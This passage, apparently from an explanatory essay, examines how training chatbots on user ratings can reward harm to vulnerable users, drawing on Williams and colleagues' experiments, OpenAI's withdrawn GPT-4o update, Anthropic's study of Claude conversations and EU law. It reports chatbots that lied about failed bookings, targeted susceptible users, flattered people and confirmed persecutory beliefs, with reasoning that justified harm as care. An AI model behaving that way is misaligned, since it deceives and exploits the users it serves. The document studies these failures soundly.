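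The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in a setting where bookings always failed, the chatbot stopped lying about the failures and began talking people out of their trips.

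All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm. The experiments therefore show what training on such ratings can do, but not how common the ratings are.

### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

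OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response.

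The update included several changes at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much harm the ratings did on their own. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands every way it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. It promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model.

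### Users in crisis

OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT replies to people in distress. In August 2025 it said that ChatGPT would remind users to take breaks and help them think through personal decisions instead of telling them what to do (Knutsson, *OpenAI limits ChatGPT's role in mental health help*). The company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion. Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises.

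In October the company published figures on how many users show signs of such a crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives them as shares of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that the company's chief executive had recently put the weekly total at 800 million, which gives the numbers in the third column:

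| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Fall in undesired replies, GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

Some people appear in more than one row. The last column comes from psychiatrists and psychologists who compared more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. More than 170 clinicians helped with the overall work, for example by writing ideal answers or rating replies. OpenAI also moved sensitive conversations to safer models and made crisis helplines easier to reach.

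OpenAI made these measurements itself, using its own definition of a good reply. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, and two people answering at random would agree half the time. The changes also concern what ChatGPT tells people, and neither OpenAI's explanation of the withdrawn update nor its October post describes what the company does with ratings from users who show signs of a crisis.

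### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published the most direct evidence on those ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to look for three risks: that the chatbot would distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. The most common severe risk was distorted belief, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, the chatbot told people that strangers or governments really were persecuting them. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which includes acute crises such as abuse or financial collapse as well as mental illness. The three risks were more common when users were more vulnerable.

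The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average. When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, users who seemed to have acted or judged against their own values gave thumbs up far less often than average, and many expressed regret. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them, and said things like "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave thumbs up more often than average, so approval was least informative about the kind of harm that people can't see for themselves.

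This doesn't show that unwell users reward harmful replies more than other people do, because the comparison grouped conversations by type of risk, not by the user's vulnerability. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker one. The classifier was also imperfect. It came within one level of a human rater's judgement more than 95% of the time, but on a scale of only four levels.

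Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw a chatbot into taking over someone's judgement, generated up to 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best. The replies it picked were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as replies picked at random. Users apparently like such replies, but the preference model neither favoured them nor selected against them.

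### The case for correcting and the case against

The argument for correction is strongest in a suicidal crisis. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside tells the psychiatrist Allen Frances that people in this state can think only of how to stop their pain, and don't realise that they will probably feel less strongly about suicide within days or even hours. A person in this state may well approve of a chatbot that agrees with them. Frances accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety, and says that a safer chatbot would be less attractive to users and much less profitable.

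Treating every rating alike applies Szasz's view to everyone, since it takes whatever a person approves of as what they want. A developer who does this has therefore taken a position on whether to correct for illness, though it may be the right one.

Whether a correction is paternalistic depends partly on what the developer corrects. Leaving someone's rating out of the training data doesn't stop them from doing anything, and no developer has a duty to train on every rating. But a chatbot does interfere with someone's life when it refuses to write the excuse they asked for, or writes a warmer message than they wanted. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI system risks disempowering users when it replaces their value judgements with its own, even when this is meant to help them. They make an exception for acute crises, where they think immediate safety should come first. That exception gives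 little guidance on most depression, anxiety and addiction, which falls between a crisis and good health.

Past mistakes in diagnosis are another reason to be wary of correcting for illness. A developer who relied on the diagnostic manual in 1972, when it classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, would have discounted the ratings of gay users. A system's stated concern for users also doesn't protect them. When Williams and colleagues had their trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being.

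### Exploiting known weaknesses

A system that can correct for someone's weaknesses has to know what they are, and it could use the same knowledge against them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate this with a simulated video service. Each video has five features related to what people enjoy, such as its genre, and five that act as tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has matching tastes and susceptibilities. The chance that a user watches a video to the end is

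exp(−T² − S²),

where T is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and S is the distance between its tricks and the user's susceptibilities. What the user gets out of watching depends only on taste, and equals 10 − 100 × T². A negative result means that they would have been better off doing something else.

Suppose one video suits a user's tastes well (T² = 0.05) but uses few of the tricks that work on them (S² = 0.6). The user will finish it 52% of the time and gain 5. Another video suits them less (T² = 0.15) but uses tricks that work on them very well (S² = 0.05). The user will finish it 82% of the time and lose 5. A service that chooses videos by how likely users are to finish them will recommend the second.

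Gorman and Armstrong simulated 150 users, with 1,000 new videos to choose from each day. A service that had full information about its users and was designed to get videos watched to the end succeeded about 77% of the time, but left users worse off by about 2.4. A service that always picked the video users would most enjoy got 46% watched to the end and left users better off by about 3. Services that started with information about only users' tastes or only their susceptibilities were equally good at getting videos watched. The one that started with only tastes did less harm at first, but the harm increased as it learned users' susceptibilities. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and infer their values from their behaviour.

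That advice is hard to follow because, as Armstrong's own theorem implies, an observer can't infer a person's values from behaviour without making assumptions about the person's biases. The simulation also supports the narrower conclusion that a developer could keep any model of a user's health away from systems that it rewards for attention or approval. Knowledge of people's weaknesses did harm in the simulation because the service aimed to get people to finish videos. If it had aimed for enjoyment, it would have had no use for the tricks. Withholding the model might still not be enough, because the chatbot that learned to target people who liked red had no model of anyone's health. It found the susceptible users because the ratings rewarded it for doing so.

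### Most people flagged as unwell may be well

Suppose a developer wants to correct only for unwell users, and has a detector that is right about 90% of unwell people and 90% of well people. If 5% of users are unwell, then among 1,000 users:

- 50 are unwell, and the detector flags 45 of them
- 950 are well, and the detector flags 95 of them.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are unwell, and a detector classifies both well and unwell users correctly 90% of the time. It flags 140 people, of whom 45, or about 32%, are unwell. The developer then treats the ratings or requests of 95 well people differently and makes no correction for five unwell ones. The detector would have to be right 95% of the time for half of the people it flags to be unwell. A second check of the flagged people, also 90% accurate, would raise the share who are unwell to 81%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of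 the first. Two models that read the same messages would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Rarer conditions are harder to detect. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that is 99% accurate both for users with those signs and for users without them will flag about 10,700 people in every million, fewer than 700 of whom will have those signs. OpenAI makes the same point about its own system, and says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. Small errors also affect the published figures, since a detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if no user were unwell.

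These calculations only concern whether someone is ill. An unwell person can be right that a reply was useless, so illness will have distorted fewer than 32% of the flagged ratings.

How sure a developer needs to be depends on what happens next. If p is the probability that the person is unwell and would benefit from a response, the response is worthwhile when

p × harm it prevents > (1 − p) × harm it does to someone who didn't need it.

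As with the smoke detector, a response that does little harm, such as showing a helpline number, can be worthwhile even when p is very low. Refusing a request might prevent 100 units of harm if the person is unwell but do 50 units of harm if the person is well. Refusal is then worthwhile only if p is above 33%, and a flag from the 90% detector puts p just below that.

### The law on vulnerability and health data

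The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if they materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so a company could break it without intending to exploit anyone.

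A chatbot that had learned to encourage gambling in people with a long-standing addiction might well fall under this ban. But the Act takes its definition of disability from an earlier directive, which refers to long-term impairments, so someone in a two-day crisis may not qualify, and neither may someone who is merely gullible. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques protects everyone, whatever their health. According to the Act's preamble, neither ban is meant to stop lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment. The Act's restrictions on emotion recognition apply only to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so they don't cover a chatbot that infers distress from typed words.

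Data-protection law makes it harder to find out who is vulnerable. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception covers protecting someone's life, but only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Inferences can count as health data. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer's order for non-prescription medicines from a pharmacy is health data, even though the customer may be buying them for somebody else. By that reasoning, a flag marking a user as probably depressed would very likely be health data, even if it is wrong two times in three. The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, and limits automated decisions that significantly affect them.

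Developers in Europe therefore have to avoid harming vulnerable users while having a reason not to find out who those users are. Explicit consent is the clearest way to satisfy both laws, which favours corrections that people have asked for. California has put more weight on detection. Since January 2026 it has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service.

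### Options for developers

Five policies are available, and a developer can combine them:

| Policy | Does the developer have to guess who is unwell? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all feedback alike | No | Approval can reward harm |
| Discard or down-weight some feedback | Yes | Loses valid complaints |
| Ask again later | Not if everyone has the same chance of being asked | Those harmed most may not answer |
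| Follow instructions the user gave in advance | Usually, to know when they apply | Few people give any |
| Refer the user to a clinician | Yes | False alarms, and no answer about the ratings |

Discarding flagged users' feedback can work even with a poor detector. Suppose that 90% of unwell users and 50% of well users like a flattering reply, while 30% and 52%, respectively, like a frank one. Among the 1,000 users, 520 like the flattering reply and 509 like the frank one, so a small minority has decided which reply everyone gets. If the developer discards the ratings of the 140 flagged users, the frank reply wins by 446 to 432. If the developer counts those ratings at half weight, the frank reply still wins, but only by about 478 to 476.

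But 70% of the unwell users in this example disliked the frank reply, and some may have had a good reason, such as finding it cold. A developer who ignored them could make the chatbot worse for the people who most need a good one. Discarding feedback also leaves five unwell users among the remaining 860, or about 0.6%. Williams and colleagues found that their chatbot targeted susceptible users when 2% of users were susceptible, and saw little sign of the effect fading as that share shrank.

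Asking again later suits brief crises, since Whiteside expects a suicidal person to feel differently within days. It is less useful in depression, which can last for months, and it may fail for false beliefs. Most of the users whom Sharma and colleagues describe as having adopted a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation. The people harmed most may also have stopped using the chatbot or died. Still, a developer could wait a week and then ask a random sample of all users whether a conversation had helped them. The developer would not have to infer anything about anyone's health, and would learn whether users later regret the replies they liked at the time.

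Instructions given in advance work like the directives that some people with bipolar disorder write, and can use the same kind of observable trigger. A user who is well could tell the chatbot to question any large purchase made after midnight, or to stop helping them cancel plans after the third time in a month. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar feature called Trusted Contact, which lets a user name someone for ChatGPT to alert if it detects a serious safety risk.

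NPR (2026) found that the feature was hard to discover. Its reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it, and ChatGPT didn't mention it to a colleague who opened a new account. When the colleague asked about it by voice, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no figures. It also said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to people who type about suicidal thoughts. By then they may be in no state to choose a contact. Holly Wilcox, a suicide-prevention expert, thinks it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

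Referral to a clinician gives the decision to someone who can ask questions, examine the person and follow them over time. It is the natural choice in a crisis, but a chatbot can only suggest it. Some of the heaviest users in Sharma and colleagues' study dismissed therapy as useless or avoided other help even when Claude recommended it. If one in ten of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week took the advice, clinicians would have 56,000 extra people to see, an unknown number of whom would have neither condition.
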